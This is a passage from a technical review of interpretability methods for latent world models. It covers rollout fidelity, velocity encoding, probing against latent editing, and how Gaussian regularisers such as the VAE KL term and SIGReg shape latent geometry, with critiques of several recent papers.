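Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider then tested actual world models on three systems: the cart-pole, a pendulum that the agent must swing up, and Reacher, an arm with two joints that must touch a target. They chose three models with different training signals. DreamerV3 reconstructs images and predicts rewards, TD-MPC2 predicts rewards and future latents, and LeWM predicts only latents. They trained each model on images and, separately, on the true state, with four random starts for each combination of model, input and system, for a total of 72 trained models. The test set for each system was 1,000 episodes of 100 steps under random actions. To check their version of LeWM, they repeated the Reacher test of Maes and colleagues and got 81.5 percent success, compared with 86 percent in the original.

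LRC measures the gap between reward and forecasts described earlier for TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3. The table shows its results for the cart-pole. The velocity error is a percentage of the error of a control trained on scrambled targets. The columns marked "with velocity" come from an experiment described below.

| Model | LRC at 10 steps, true state | LRC at 10 steps, images | LRC at 10 steps, images with velocity | Velocity error, images | Velocity error, images with velocity |
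|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 95.2 | 63.8 | 37.9 | 9.5 | 8.1 |
| TD-MPC2 | 97.4 | 29.6 | 80.8 | 11.5 | 1.9 |
| LeWM | 100.0 | 96.7 | 99.6 | 10.2 | 1.3 |

The most extreme case is a version of TD-MPC2 that received one image frame and the true velocities. It scored 865 out of 1,000 on the cart-pole, but its LRC was 5 percent at 30 steps. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest two explanations. Training on rewards may allow shortcuts that suit the task, or the networks that choose actions and estimate future reward may hold predictive information that the dynamics model lacks. No one has tested either explanation directly yet.

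LeWM has no such networks and has to plan through its rollouts. It failed on the cart-pole when trained on images, scoring 151, but scored 757 when trained on the true state, with an LRC of 99.9 percent at 30 steps. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider say in summary that none of the models solves its task by faithfully modelling the dynamics. This is fair for the models trained on images, but the state-trained LeWM is close to an exception. LeWM's planner also had help from a network trained on true simulator states, which it used to score predicted latents because planning by distance in the latent space, as the original LeWM does, earned less reward.

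#### Velocity

The probe results suggest that one cause is poorly encoded velocity. Errors for positions and angles were between 0 and 7 percent in most conditions, and models trained on images did about as well as those trained on states. Errors for velocities ran from 3 to 22 percent, and models trained on images were consistently worse. The errors grew when the cart or pole moved fast, which is also when a mistake does the most damage to a rollout.

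Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested whether velocity explains the poor rollouts by training new cart-pole models on images together with the true velocities. The models received the velocities only while encoding observations and had to predict them during a rollout. TD-MPC2's LRC at 10 steps rose from 29.6 to 80.8 percent. LeWM's was already high and rose slightly. DreamerV3's fell from 63.8 to 37.9 percent, although the paper's text describes this as no effect. It may have fallen because DreamerV3's encoder received the velocities but the part that predicts from memory did not, so the two no longer matched.

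Better velocities did little to improve reward. TD-MPC2's reward hardly changed, DreamerV3's fell, and LeWM's rose from 151 to 178. Even a LeWM with an LRC of 94.4 percent at 30 steps scored only 195. Swinging the pole up takes much longer than 30 steps, so a forecast that is accurate over 30 steps can still be too short for planning.

#### Nonlinear observations

The images were also difficult because pixels depend in a complicated way on the five smooth quantities that make up the state. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider isolated this effect by replacing the images with a scrambled version of the true state. Each layer of the scrambling multiplied the five numbers by a fixed matrix, and between layers a simple function shrank the negative values. The scrambling is invertible, so a perfect encoder could undo it exactly.

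LeWM solved the cart-pole with no scrambling or one layer of it, but failed with two or three layers and with ordinary images. The probe's position error was about 0.5 percent with one layer, above 1.5 percent with two, and slightly above 1 percent with ordinary images. Success and failure thus corresponded to a difference of about one percentage point in probe error. These few conditions don't establish a threshold, but an error of 1 percent would look excellent in most probing studies.

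All three systems are deterministic and have few variables. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider leave open whether their results extend to environments that are random, discrete, much larger or less fully observable. They also tested only three families of models.

#### Can training fix it?

Schmidt and colleagues report large gains from training a model on whole rollouts instead of only on the next step. Their dynamics model predicts how fast the latent is changing, and a numerical step adds the resulting change to the current latent. On the cart-pole, with SIGReg as the regulariser, lengthening the training rollout from 1 step to 20 raised the LRC at one second from 0 to 86.4 percent. Their two main models averaged 96 and 98 percent across the three systems, compared with 52 percent for DreamerV3 and 16 percent for TD-MPC2.

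On the cart-pole, the better model nevertheless earned a reward of only 232, compared with 894 for TD-MPC2. The better model had a harder task, because its planner worked from an image of the goal and received no rewards. The LRC may also overstate the model's quality, since it picked out the true future less than 40 percent of the time on the cart-pole. On the pendulum, where that figure was 88 percent, the same method earned 826.

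LeWM's LRC depends heavily on the test. Schmidt and colleagues report 0 percent at one second, averaged over the three systems, while Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider had earlier measured 96.7 percent on the cart-pole after 10 steps. Schmidt and colleagues' test was longer, since one second of cart-pole is 50 steps. For the pendulum and the cart-pole, they also trained LeWM only on random actions, whereas the earlier study included episodes from a skilled controller.

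### Whether forecasts depend on what a probe reads

LRC measures whether forecasts are right, but not what they depend on. *What Can Latent World Models Know?* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a simulation where a robot finger pushes an object across a flat surface. The object's mass, drag and stiffness (how hard it pushes back on contact) change between episodes, but it always looks the same, so a model can learn these properties only from motion and touch. For example, while the object glides freely, its speed falls as $e^{-\gamma t}$, where $\gamma$ is the drag.

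Tan and colleagues made three measurements for each property. A network trained directly on the raw recordings showed how much of the property they reveal. A linear probe showed how much of it an inspector can read from the latent. For the forecasts, they compared two slopes:

$$S = \frac{\text{change in the forecast per unit of the property}}{\text{change in the true outcome per unit of the property}}.$$

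$S$ is 1 if more drag shortens forecast glides by the same amount as real ones, and 0 if the forecast ignores drag. Because the simulator draws the properties at random, a slope near 1 is good evidence that the property affects the forecast, but it doesn't show which part of the latent carries the effect.

#### What the model has to predict

The contents of the latent depended heavily on the training targets. When a model received touch as an input but predicted only future latents, a probe for stiffness scored an $R^2$ of −0.01. The score was 0.43 for a model that predicted touch without receiving it, and 0.50 for one that did both. A probe on the recordings scored 0.78. Stiffness hardly changes how the object moves, so training a model to predict only latents does little to preserve it.

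Real robot data gave the same result. Tan and colleagues trained models on recordings of a robot arm with a force sensor and tested them on tasks left out of training. A probe for the current force scored 0.91 on an untrained network that received the sensor's signal. Training the network on visual targets alone lowered the score to −0.16, meaning the probe could no longer recover the force. When the network was trained to predict force as well, the probe scored 0.88.

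#### Readable but not used, and used but not readable

The model used drag in its forecasts even though a linear probe had trouble reading it from the latent. A network trained on the recordings recovered drag from free glides almost exactly, with a score of 0.99, while a linear probe on the model's latent did much worse. Yet the model's forecasts of how far an object would glide depended on drag almost exactly as the real distances did, with $S = 1.04$.

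A latent can support accurate forecasts even when a linear probe can't recover drag from it. Suppose the latent stores an object's last two speeds. If the speed drops from 0.8 to 0.4, or from 0.4 to 0.2, the drag is the same, and the next speed is half the last one. A nonlinear predictor can compute the next speed from the ratio of the two stored speeds without computing drag separately. A linear probe can't recover that ratio because it can only compute a weighted sum of the speeds.

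A model with extra training targets designed to make the properties easy to read showed the opposite pattern. A linear probe recovered drag from its latent almost perfectly on the same glides, but the model's forecast distances grew as drag increased, when they should have shrunk. The mismatch was milder for mass. The extra targets raised the probe score for mass from 0.10 to 0.48, but when Tan and colleagues compared a push with no push from the same starting state, the slope for the predicted effect rose only from 0.05 to 0.23, and the error of that prediction didn't fall.

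To test whether the errors came from the latent or from the part that turns it into a forecast, they froze the model and trained new prediction networks on top. Some predicted future latents, and others predicted the effect of the push directly. For the model with extra targets, the error was 0.34 when the networks predicted latents and 0.19 when they predicted the effect, on a scale where predicting no effect scores 1. Supplying the true mass, drag and stiffness barely helped the networks that predicted latents. So in this test, the latent contained more information about the push's effect than the model's usual way of forecasting used.

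However, that error doesn't measure whether a forecast uses mass. In the model without extra targets, the same change of objective also cut the error to 0.19, but the slope for mass stayed at 0.06. The improvement must have come from other information, such as where the finger and object were.

The simulated world is two-dimensional and has three hidden properties, and the models have about five million parameters. Larger models may keep more information without special targets. In the mass tests, the models also received the object's true position and velocity.

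### Changing the latent along a probe's direction

An inspector can test more directly whether a model's predictions depend on a latent by editing it. The weights of a linear probe define a direction in the latent space. Zhang took the directions for the ball's and paddle's positions in Breakout and moved the hidden states in one layer of IRIS along them by varying amounts. Zhang then measured the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without each edit. Larger edits changed the predictions more, with correlations of about 0.97 between edit size and KL divergence. Zhang concludes that the model uses these representations and doesn't merely contain them.

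The correlation is weak support for that conclusion. For a smooth network and small edits, the divergence grows roughly as

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx c\,\alpha^2,$$

where $c$ depends on the direction and is positive for almost any direction that affects the output at all. If the edits are evenly spaced from zero upwards, the correlation between $\alpha$ and $\alpha^2$ is itself about 0.97. A random direction could therefore produce the same figure. Zhang reports no random directions for comparison.

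The size of the effect is more informative. At $\alpha = 40$, the paddle edit changed the predictions about 16 times as much as the ball edits, with divergences of 0.033 and 0.002. This suggests that the paddle's direction matters more than the ball's. But without a comparison edit along a random direction of the same length, we can't tell whether 0.002 is more than an arbitrary edit of that size would cause.

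The divergence also doesn't show what changed. If the direction controls the ball's horizontal position, the ball in the prediction should move sideways by a predictable distance and nothing else should change. A large divergence could equally come from a blurred ball or a missing brick.

There is a further problem with the direction itself. Suppose two coordinates hold

$$z_1 = p + b, \qquad z_2 = b,$$

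where $p$ is the cart's position and $b$ the brightness of the lamp. A probe reads the position as $z_1 - z_2$, so its direction is $(1, -1)$. Moving the latent one unit that way on each coordinate raises the position by 2, but it also lowers the brightness by 1. When the real cart moves, only $z_1$ changes. The best direction for reading a quantity is thus not always the direction in which the latent moves when that quantity changes, and an edit along it can alter the forecast through something else.

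Zhang's other test replaced parts of the model's input. IRIS represents each frame as 16 symbols, each covering one region of the picture, and Zhang replaced one symbol at a time with zeros, an average or a random symbol. The symbols' order of importance was nearly the same for all three replacements. In Breakout, replacing the symbol that covers the score and some bricks had the largest effect, changing about half of the predicted symbols. This shows that predictions depend on that region of the picture, but a region holds many quantities, and the test can't show which of them the predictions depend on.

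#### When one direction is not enough

An edit that has no effect is also hard to interpret. Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, examined two families of large video encoders, V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2, which take no actions as input. Using videos of a simulated rolling ball, they tried to change the direction of motion represented inside V-JEPA 2. Editing along one probe's direction left the decoded angle more than 80 degrees from the target, while editing along all the directions they had found brought it within half a degree. Reading the ball's direction took roughly 40 to 50 features at that depth in the network, so a failed edit along one of them is only weak evidence that the network doesn't use the quantity.

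The successful edit is also inconclusive, because Joseph and colleagues judged it by the angle decoded from the edited activations, not by a forecast of where the ball would go.

The ablations by Joseph and colleagues come closer to testing whether the network uses the information that can be read from it. The ball's direction becomes readable about a third of the way through the network, as does the difference between possible and impossible events, such as an object vanishing. In those layers, they blocked attention between patches of video that were close together in space, time or both. Guessing would tell possible events from impossible ones 50 percent of the time.

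| Blocked attention | Ball direction ($R^2$) | Impossible events (% correct) | Image classification (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3 | 33.7 |
| Within 7 patches in space | 0.93 | 62.2 | 33.5 |
| Within 3 steps in time | 0.83 | 51.9 | 30.3 |
| Within 3 patches and 1 step | 0.14 | 61.7 | 33.1 |

Image classification accuracy barely drops in these rows, so the damage isn't general. Much wider blocks did reduce it, to as low as 11.2 percent. Joseph and colleagues conclude that local attention supports both physical tasks.

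The rows also suggest that judging an event doesn't depend on the ball's direction in any simple way. Blocking attention in time left the direction fairly readable but reduced the judgement to chance. Blocking it in both space and time made the direction almost unreadable, yet the judgement stayed above chance. The geometry is consistent with this, since the two kinds of probe use directions in the encoder's representation that overlap about as much as random ones would. However, all of these results are probe scores on the encoder and don't measure forecasts.

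#### Comparing the response with the simulator's

A stricter experiment edits the latent and checks whether the forecast changes as the real system would. Francisco, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Recovered or Memorized?*, tried this on 35 versions of TD-MPC2 trained on the pendulum, in seven settings with five random starts each. They replaced part of the latent with the corresponding part for another state, ran the model forward, and compared the change in its forecast, $\Delta \hat y$, with the simulator's, $\Delta y$:

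$$\text{relative error} = \frac{\|\Delta \hat y - \Delta y\|}{\|\Delta y\|}.$$

The denominator also has a small constant to avoid division by zero. A model that didn't respond to the edit at all would score 1. The averages for the seven settings were between 0.84 and 1.05 after 5 steps, between 1.29 and 1.61 after 10 steps, and between 1.73 and 2.27 after 25 steps. At 10 and 25 steps, the predicted responses were therefore worse on average than no response.

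The same models gave reasonable forecasts when their latents were not edited. At 10 steps, forecasts in six of the seven settings were significantly better than those of a program that looks up the most similar recorded observation and replays what followed. At 25 steps, forecasts in none of the settings were significantly better than predicting no motion. So a model's forecasts can follow the recorded paths for a while even though the model responds wrongly to a change in its latent.

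The method itself may cause some of the error. Francisco and colleagues used a linear map to translate latents into observations, and they both fitted the map and tested the edits on states outside the range of the training data. They acknowledge that the latent may encode the pendulum's dynamics nonlinearly, or outside the part they edited. Repeating the procedure on an exact simulator with scrambled coordinates, like the one Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider built, would show how much error the method produces when the model is perfectly faithful.

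## What a Gaussian prior does to the shape of a latent space

A ring, a gap between two clusters or a small number of dimensions in a latent space may reflect the environment, but a regulariser can also create or erase such patterns. A VAE's KL term and SIGReg both push latents towards a standard Gaussian, but in different ways, and an inspector needs to understand the difference before interpreting the shape of a latent space.

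### Splitting the KL term

A VAE's KL term compares the encoder's distribution with the prior one image at a time. Hoffman and Johnson (2016), in *ELBO surgery*, showed that its average over $N$ training images is the sum of two quantities:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid x_n)\,\|\,p(z)\big) = I(n;z) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

Here $q(z)$ is the average of the encoder's $N$ distributions, which describes the cloud that the latents of the whole dataset form together. The mutual information $I(n;z)$ measures how much a latent reveals about which image produced it. The last term measures the mismatch between the cloud and the prior. The proof splits the logarithm,

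$$\log\frac{q(z \mid x_n)}{p(z)} = \log\frac{q(z \mid x_n)}{q(z)} + \log\frac{q(z)}{p(z)},$$

and averages each part over images and latents.

Suppose one coordinate records only whether a lamp is on, and the lamp is on in half the frames. The encoder outputs a mean of 0.995 or −0.995 with a standard deviation of 0.1, so the coordinate's overall variance is 1, the same as the prior's. The KL term is 2.30 nats for every frame. Of this, 0.69 nats is the one bit of information about whether the lamp is on. The other 1.61 nats come from the mismatch between the coordinate's two narrow peaks and the prior's bell curve.

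Only the mismatch depends on the prior. A prior equal to $q(z)$ would remove it and leave a cost of 0.69 nats, but Hoffman and Johnson consider this impractical because the calculation would need the whole training set at every step. They measured both parts, in nats, for VAEs of three sizes trained on the MNIST digits:

| Latent coordinates | Average KL | Information | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
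| 2 | 7.41 | 7.20 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 19.17 | 10.82 | 8.35 |
| 20 | 20.2 | 10.67 | 9.53 |

Hoffman and Johnson conclude that the larger VAEs have trouble matching the prior, and that a large mismatch is a sign of strong and possibly unwanted regularisation. Their numbers support this less strongly than they seem to, because the information term can't exceed $\ln 60{,}000 = 11.0$ nats, the amount needed to pick out one image from 60,000. If the average KL is 19.17 nats, at least 8.17 of them must be mismatch, whatever the cloud's overall shape. The 60,000 narrow distributions leave empty space between them in ten dimensions, and the formula counts that space as mismatch. With two coordinates, the limit doesn't matter and the cloud is very close to a Gaussian.

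### How SIGReg works

Training with a VAE's loss makes the latent less precise as well as more Gaussian. LeWM's encoder adds no noise, and SIGReg measures only how far a batch of latents departs from a Gaussian. Its value is almost the same whether a coordinate records the cart's position to the nearest centimetre or the nearest millimetre, as long as the distribution of latents keeps the same shape.

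LeWM's prediction loss limits what its latent contains. SIGReg holds each coordinate's variance near 1, so a coordinate that followed a randomly flickering lamp would add about 1 to the squared prediction error. LeWM's training therefore favours quantities the model can predict, whereas a VAE's training favours quantities that change many pixels.

Maes and colleagues compute SIGReg in four steps:

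1. Draw 1,024 random directions in the 192-dimensional latent space.
2. Project every latent in the batch onto each direction, which gives one number per latent.
3. Compare each direction's numbers with a standard Gaussian, using the Epps–Pulley test.
4. Average the 1,024 test scores.

The Epps–Pulley test compares characteristic functions, which describe a distribution through the average of $e^{ith}$ over its values $h$. For a standard Gaussian this average is $e^{-t^2/2}$. For $B$ projected latents $h_1, \dots, h_B$, the score is

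$$T = \int w(t)\,\left|\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} e^{ith_b} - e^{-t^2/2}\right|^2 dt,$$

where the weight $w(t)$ shrinks as $t$ moves away from zero. If half the numbers are 1 and half are −1, their characteristic function is $\cos t$. At $t = 2$ it equals −0.42, compared with 0.14 for the Gaussian, and the difference raises the score. Testing one direction at a time is legitimate because of the Cramér–Wold theorem, by which a cloud whose projections onto all directions are standard Gaussians must itself be an isotropic Gaussian.

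SIGReg is a much weaker test on a finite batch than the theorem suggests. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, searched for batches of 256 latents that scored well on SIGReg although they used only some of their 64 dimensions. Every such batch that used 48 dimensions passed the test, as did 90 percent of those that used 32. Testing along more directions didn't help, but using larger batches did.

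Sampling noise can hide unused latent dimensions. If latents of length $d$ use only $r$ dimensions equally, with the same total variance as if they used all $d$, some directions have too much variance and others too little. The spread of these variances across directions is $2(d-r)/(r(d+2))$, but a variance estimate from $B$ samples has a spread of about $2/B$ even for a perfect Gaussian. LeWM trains with batches of 128 and a latent of 192 numbers. If its latents used only 96 dimensions, the spread across directions would be 0.010, compared with 0.016 from sampling noise, so the missing half would be hard to detect in any one batch.

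Training averages over many thousands of batches, which can reveal departures from a Gaussian that are too small to detect in a single batch. But Das and Chaudhari found that image encoders trained with SIGReg used far fewer effective dimensions than were available throughout training. An inspector therefore shouldn't assume that a latent is Gaussian just because the loss includes SIGReg.

### Why choose a Gaussian?

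Balestriero and LeCun introduced SIGReg for image encoders in *LeJEPA* (2025). Many distributions would prevent collapse to a single latent, but they chose the isotropic Gaussian because they could prove it minimises the expected error over tasks people might later train on the latent.

Equal variances are the safer choice for someone who doesn't yet know which quantity will matter. A regularised linear probe shrinks its estimate of a quantity by a factor of $v/(v+\alpha)$, where $v$ is the variance of the coordinate that stores it and $\alpha$ is the strength of the regularisation. With $\alpha = 0.1$, if a latent stores the cart's position with variance 1.9 and the pole's angle with variance 0.1, the probe recovers 95 percent of the cart's movement but only 50 percent of the pole's. If both variances are 1, it recovers 91 percent of each. This example doesn't explain the choice of a bell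 shape, for which *LeJEPA* relies on its proof.

Das and Chaudhari object that the optimality claim holds only in the worst case over all tasks, and that real tasks have structure. In the example, someone who needs only the cart would do better with the unequal variances. An inspector is somewhere in between. They have a list of quantities to check but also worry about quantities that aren't on it, and equal variances are an advantage for those.

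### An angle on a line or in a disc

An encoder with a single coordinate has to cut the circle of pole angles somewhere. Suppose all angles are equally common and the encoded latents match the Gaussian prior exactly. Two poles one degree either side of the cut then have latents about 5.5 apart, while the same two-degree difference at the opposite point of the circle gives latents only 0.014 apart, about 400 times closer. A pole that swings smoothly past the cut jumps from one end of the plot to the other.

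With two coordinates, the encoder can store the sine and cosine of the angle without a cut. If it multiplies both by $\sqrt{2}$, each has mean 0 and variance 1, and they are uncorrelated, as in a standard two-dimensional Gaussian. But the latents form a ring, and a Gaussian is densest in the middle, where the ring is empty. A Gaussian coordinate also falls outside ±1.41, the limits of the ring, about 16 percent of the time.

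To match the prior better, the encoder has to move some latents inwards and others outwards until they fill the disc. It might do this by making the distance from the centre depend on another quantity, such as the cart's position. The direction from the centre still encodes the angle, but a linear probe for the angle's sine on these two coordinates would now reach an $R^2$ of only 0.79. An inspector would see a round blob and might miss that one of the variables is periodic.

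SIGReg should push much less strongly against a ring in a wide latent. A random direction mixes all 192 coordinates, and a sum of many independent quantities is nearly Gaussian whatever their individual distributions. This is consistent with an experiment in *Sensorimotor World Models* (Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf, 2026), which trained a model with SIGReg on Reacher, an arm with two rotating joints. A linear probe recovered the joint angles from the 192 coordinates with an $R^2$ of 0.999. The danger to a ring is greatest in the narrow latents that an inspector would fit for plotting.

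### Clusters without a gap

A Gaussian prior also has a single peak with no gaps, so the KL term can pull separate clusters together. In the lamp example, the KL term was 2.30 nats when the encoder's standard deviation was 0.1. If the standard deviation rises to 0.5 and the means move in to ±0.87, the KL term falls to 0.69 nats. The two distributions then overlap enough that a decoder given only one latent would get the lamp's state wrong about 4 percent of the time. Training favors this change if the saving of 1.61 nats, multiplied by $\beta$, exceeds the added reconstruction error. A lamp that lights the whole picture would probably keep its two clusters, but a small indicator light might not.

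An encoder without noise can also reduce the mismatch by spreading out the frames within each cluster until they fill the gap. Some frames with the lamp on then lie beside frames with the lamp off. On a plot, brightness would appear to vary continuously, although the lamp has no intermediate setting.

The MNIST results suggest that VAEs pack clusters closely. With two coordinates, the mismatch for ten kinds of digit was only 0.21 nats, compared with 1.61 for two well-separated lamp settings. A cloud that close to a Gaussian can't contain much empty space between its digits. Hoffman and Johnson don't draw this conclusion, but they suggest priors with several peaks for VAEs whose latents can't fit under a single peak.

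### A simple world in a wide latent

LeWM planned worse than PLDM on Two-Room, although the two had equally good probe scores. The state in this task is only two numbers, the agent's coordinates. Maes and colleagues suggest that such a simple dataset makes it hard for the encoder to fill a 192-dimensional Gaussian, and that trying to do so may leave the latent less structured. Elsewhere in the paper, they point to the dynamics model or the planner instead, because the probe scores were equal.

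The two explanations are compatible, because a latent can be easy to probe and still have a geometry that misleads a planner. Let $p$ be a position between 0 and 1, with all positions equally common, and let the encoder fill its 192 coordinates with

$$z_k = \sqrt{2}\,\cos(\pi k p), \qquad k = 1, \dots, 192.$$

Every coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1, and no two are correlated, so the latents appear to use all 192 dimensions. A linear probe predicts $p$ almost perfectly, since $z_1$ alone accounts for 98.5 percent of the variance in $p$. But the squared distance between two latents is about 384 for almost any two positions more than a few hundredths apart. LeWM's planner relies on these distances, so it would get almost no guidance until the agent had nearly reached its goal.

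A trained encoder is unlikely to go this far, because small errors in position would make the fast-changing coordinates hard to predict. Still, the example shows how a Gaussian target can make one real variable look like many to an inspector who counts directions with substantial variance.

#### Relaxing the Gaussian

*Sub-JEPA* (Zhao, Nie and colleagues, 2026) tested the first explanation by weakening the constraint. It applies SIGReg separately in each of 32 random six-dimensional subspaces, which stay fixed during training. For Push-T, it uses 16 subspaces of 12 dimensions each. The rest of the model is the same as LeWM.

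An isotropic Gaussian in 192 dimensions fixes all 18,528 variances and covariances of the coordinates. Constraining only 32 subspaces of six dimensions imposes $32 \times 21 = 672$ conditions on these variances and covariances, which leaves the encoder more freedom. The table gives the percentage of planning tasks that each model completed.

| Model | Two-Room | Reacher | Push-T | Robot-arm cube |
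|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLDM | 97.0 | 78.0 | 78.0 | 65.0 |
| DINO-WM | 100.0 | 79.0 | 74.0 | 86.0 |
| LeWM | 84.3 | 82.7 | 84.7 | 67.3 |
| Sub-JEPA | 95.0 | 84.0 | 89.0 | 76.3 |

The figures for LeWM and Sub-JEPA are averages over six random seeds, and Zhao and colleagues took the other figures from Maes and colleagues. Sub-JEPA closed most of the gap on Two-Room, as the explanation predicts. Part of that gain may be noise or small differences in the code, because Sub-JEPA with a single 192-dimensional subspace, which is nearly the same as LeWM, scored 87.0. Raising the number of subspaces from 1 to 32 still added 8 points. On Reacher, the gain of 1.3 points is well within the variation between seeds.

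Zhao and colleagues also measured effective rank, an estimate of how many directions the latents use. The rank fell most on Two-Room and the cube task, where planning improved most. This supports their account, but they tested only four tasks, and the robot-arm task is the most visually complex of them, so the benefit isn't limited to simple worlds.

#### Tightening it

Yu, Hu and Xu (2026), in *QQWorld*, diagnosed almost the opposite problem, that LeWM's latents aren't Gaussian enough. In a true 192-dimensional Gaussian, 10 percent of samples lie beyond a certain distance from the origin. They found 31.5 percent of LeWM's latents beyond that distance.

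They trace these outliers to the Epps–Pulley test. For a projected latent far out at distance $h$ from the centre, the gradient that pulls it back is approximately

$$\sqrt{\pi}\,h\,e^{-h^2/4}.$$

By this formula, the pull is strongest at $h = 1.41$. At $h = 5$ it is about 90 times weaker, so it has almost no effect on a latent that far out.

QQWorld replaces the test with a rank-by-rank comparison. It sorts the projected numbers and penalises the squared difference between each one and the value a Gaussian sample would have at that rank, so the pull toward the Gaussian now grows with the size of the error. The share of latents in the outer region fell from 31.5 to 12.3 percent, and the typical error in matching the Gaussian's values fell from 0.157 to 0.121. Yu and colleagues report that average planning success over four tasks also rose.

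Planning improved both when Sub-JEPA relaxed the Gaussian constraint and when QQWorld enforced it more strictly. These results don't conflict, because Sub-JEPA reduces the pressure to use every dimension, while QQWorld pulls in extreme values. Neither result shows that a latent is better simply because it is more or less Gaussian.

### What other priors favour

A uniform distribution on a circle suits the pole's angle, because the encoder doesn't have to cut the circle of angles open or spread it over a disc. It suits the cart's position badly, because the encoder would have to place the two ends of the rail next to each other. The uniform prior also assumes that all angles are equally common. In recordings of a skilled controller the pole is almost always upright, so an encoder that matched this prior would spread a few degrees of pole angle over most of the circle.

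With many coordinates, a Gaussian is nearly the same as a sphere. Latents from a 192-dimensional Gaussian lie about 13.9 from the origin, give or take 0.7, so they form a thin shell. The Gaussian also requires a latent's length to be independent of its direction, which Das and Chaudhari argue is a mistake. *LeJEPA* trains an encoder to give similar latents to different crops of one image. When those latents point in different directions, the squared distance between them grows with their length, so the loss is lower if such images have short latents.

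Das and Chaudhari tested this by setting separate targets for length and direction. On a set of 100 image classes, a linear probe was 78.9 percent accurate with SIGReg, 81.0 percent with the separate targets, and 80.0 percent when they also penalized dependence between length and direction. Das and Chaudhari tested only image encoders, but LeWM's prediction error is also a squared distance, so its hard-to-predict frames may have shorter latents too. If latents shrink towards the origin when the cart nears the end of its rail, their length may reflect predictability instead of position.

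A mixture prior has several peaks, so it favours clusters. With one peak for each lamp setting, the KL penalty on the lamp coordinate would be 0.69 nats instead of 2.30, and it would no longer pull the settings together. For a cart that visits every part of its rail equally often, the same prior would push the encoder to leave a gap in the middle of the position coordinate, and the inspector might report two modes of behaviour that don't exist. Categorical latents like DreamerV3's go further and divide every quantity into separate values.

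A sparse autoencoder's penalty on activity has the same effect as an exponential prior, which is highest at zero. That prior also depends on the direction of the coordinate axes. An isotropic Gaussian is unchanged by rotation, so it doesn't favor storing the pole's angle in one coordinate over spreading it across several.

### Predicting the action

A regulariser can also prevent collapse without prescribing any shape. Ivashkov and colleagues train a small network to work out, from the latents of two consecutive frames, which action the agent took between them. The loss is

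$$L = \|\hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1}\|^2 + \lambda\,\|\hat a_t - a_t\|^2.$$

If every image had the same latent, the network could only predict the average action, so the second term trains the encoder to keep information that helps predict the action.

The first test used images of coloured dots, for which the correct latent structure was known. When the actions moved a single dot, two principal components accounted for almost all the variance in a 64-dimensional latent, and a grid of dot positions mapped to a nearly square grid in the latent space. The number of components rose to four when two dots moved independently, but stayed at two when they moved together. When a second dot moved at random, the encoder left it out of the latent, because its position gave no information about the action and could not be predicted.

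The shape of the latent also followed the system more closely than a Gaussian target would require. In Two-Room, the first two components formed a map of the floor, with an empty band where the wall is. In Reacher, the two joint angles appeared as circles spread over four components, as expected when each angle is represented by its sine and cosine. SIGReg's latents seemed less consistently organised around the quantities the agent controls, though this is a judgement from plots.

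What the latent contains depends on what the agent can do. In another test, the images showed a triangle that could move and turn. When turning wasn't among the agent's actions, a decoder trained afterwards drew a blurred average of all the triangle's orientations. The latent may also encode quantities less well when the agent affects them only indirectly. In Push-T, where the agent moves a block by pushing it, a linear probe for the block's orientation scored an $R^2$ of 0.66, compared with 0.93 under SIGReg. With a nonlinear probe, the scores were 0.88 and 0.99. The cart-pole's controller likewise moves the pole only through the cart, so this objective could weaken the latent's record of the pole, which matters most.

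The two regularisers did about equally well at planning on the three two-dimensional tasks, and action prediction did better on the robot-arm task, with 84 percent success against 59. But a car can't control a pedestrian, and the action-prediction loss doesn't train the encoder to record one whose movements don't affect the car. Ivashkov and colleagues acknowledge that the method may discard information that other tasks need. Their encoder also reads one frame at a time, so its latents can miss velocities.

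### A KL term on sparse features

Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, combined a sparse autoencoder with a VAE and tested it on activations from a one-layer language model. Their autoencoder has 2,048 features and keeps only the 256 most active for each token (a word or part of a word). The variational version treats each feature's activity as the mean of a Gaussian and adds a KL term that pulls this distribution towards a standard Gaussian.

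Public implementations usually fix the standard deviation at 1 and draw no random samples. The KL formula then reduces to

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \tfrac12 \sum_i \mu_i^2,$$

which is an ordinary penalty on squared activity. Baker and Li confirmed the equivalence by training each version from 13 random seeds. Once they had matched five details of the code, such as how the weights start, they found no measurable difference between the variational autoencoder and an ordinary one with the squared penalty.

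Without the penalty, the autoencoder reproduced 90 percent of the variance in the activations, and it selected about three quarters of its features less than a tenth as often as it would if it used all features equally. With the penalty, it reproduced 85 percent of the variance, and almost no features were that rare. A squared penalty is lower when similar features share activity. One feature with activity $c$ has a penalty proportional to $c^2$, but two features that point in the same direction can each have activity $c/2$, for a total proportional to $c^2/2$. A penalty proportional to activity would be the same in both cases. On the cart-pole, the squared penalty might therefore cause an impact at the end of the rail to appear weakly in several units instead of having its own.

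When Baker and Li let the autoencoder learn its standard deviations and draw random samples, it reproduced only 33 percent of the variance at a KL weight of 0.0001. Removing the KL term raised this to 35 percent, which recovered just 3.9 percent of what had been lost. Nearly all the damage came from the noise. The autoencoder adds it before selecting the most active features, so two passes over the same token shared hardly more features than two random selections would. At higher weights the KL term also did harm, and by 0.01 the reconstruction was useless.

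These results come from one layer of one small language model, and *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* reports better results for a different hybrid, so the results here don't rule out every hybrid. They suggest that an inspector who wants sparse features from a world model should not add a Gaussian prior by default, and should check what any code labeled variational actually does.

### Refitting under a second prior

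An inspector can check whether a pattern comes from the prior by fitting the latent again under a different prior and keeping only the structure that appears in both fits. This test is an inference from the KL identity, not an established procedure. Hoffman and Johnson show that the prior enters the loss only through the mismatch term, and they propose using that term to diagnose priors that are too rigid. They don't suggest comparing two fits.

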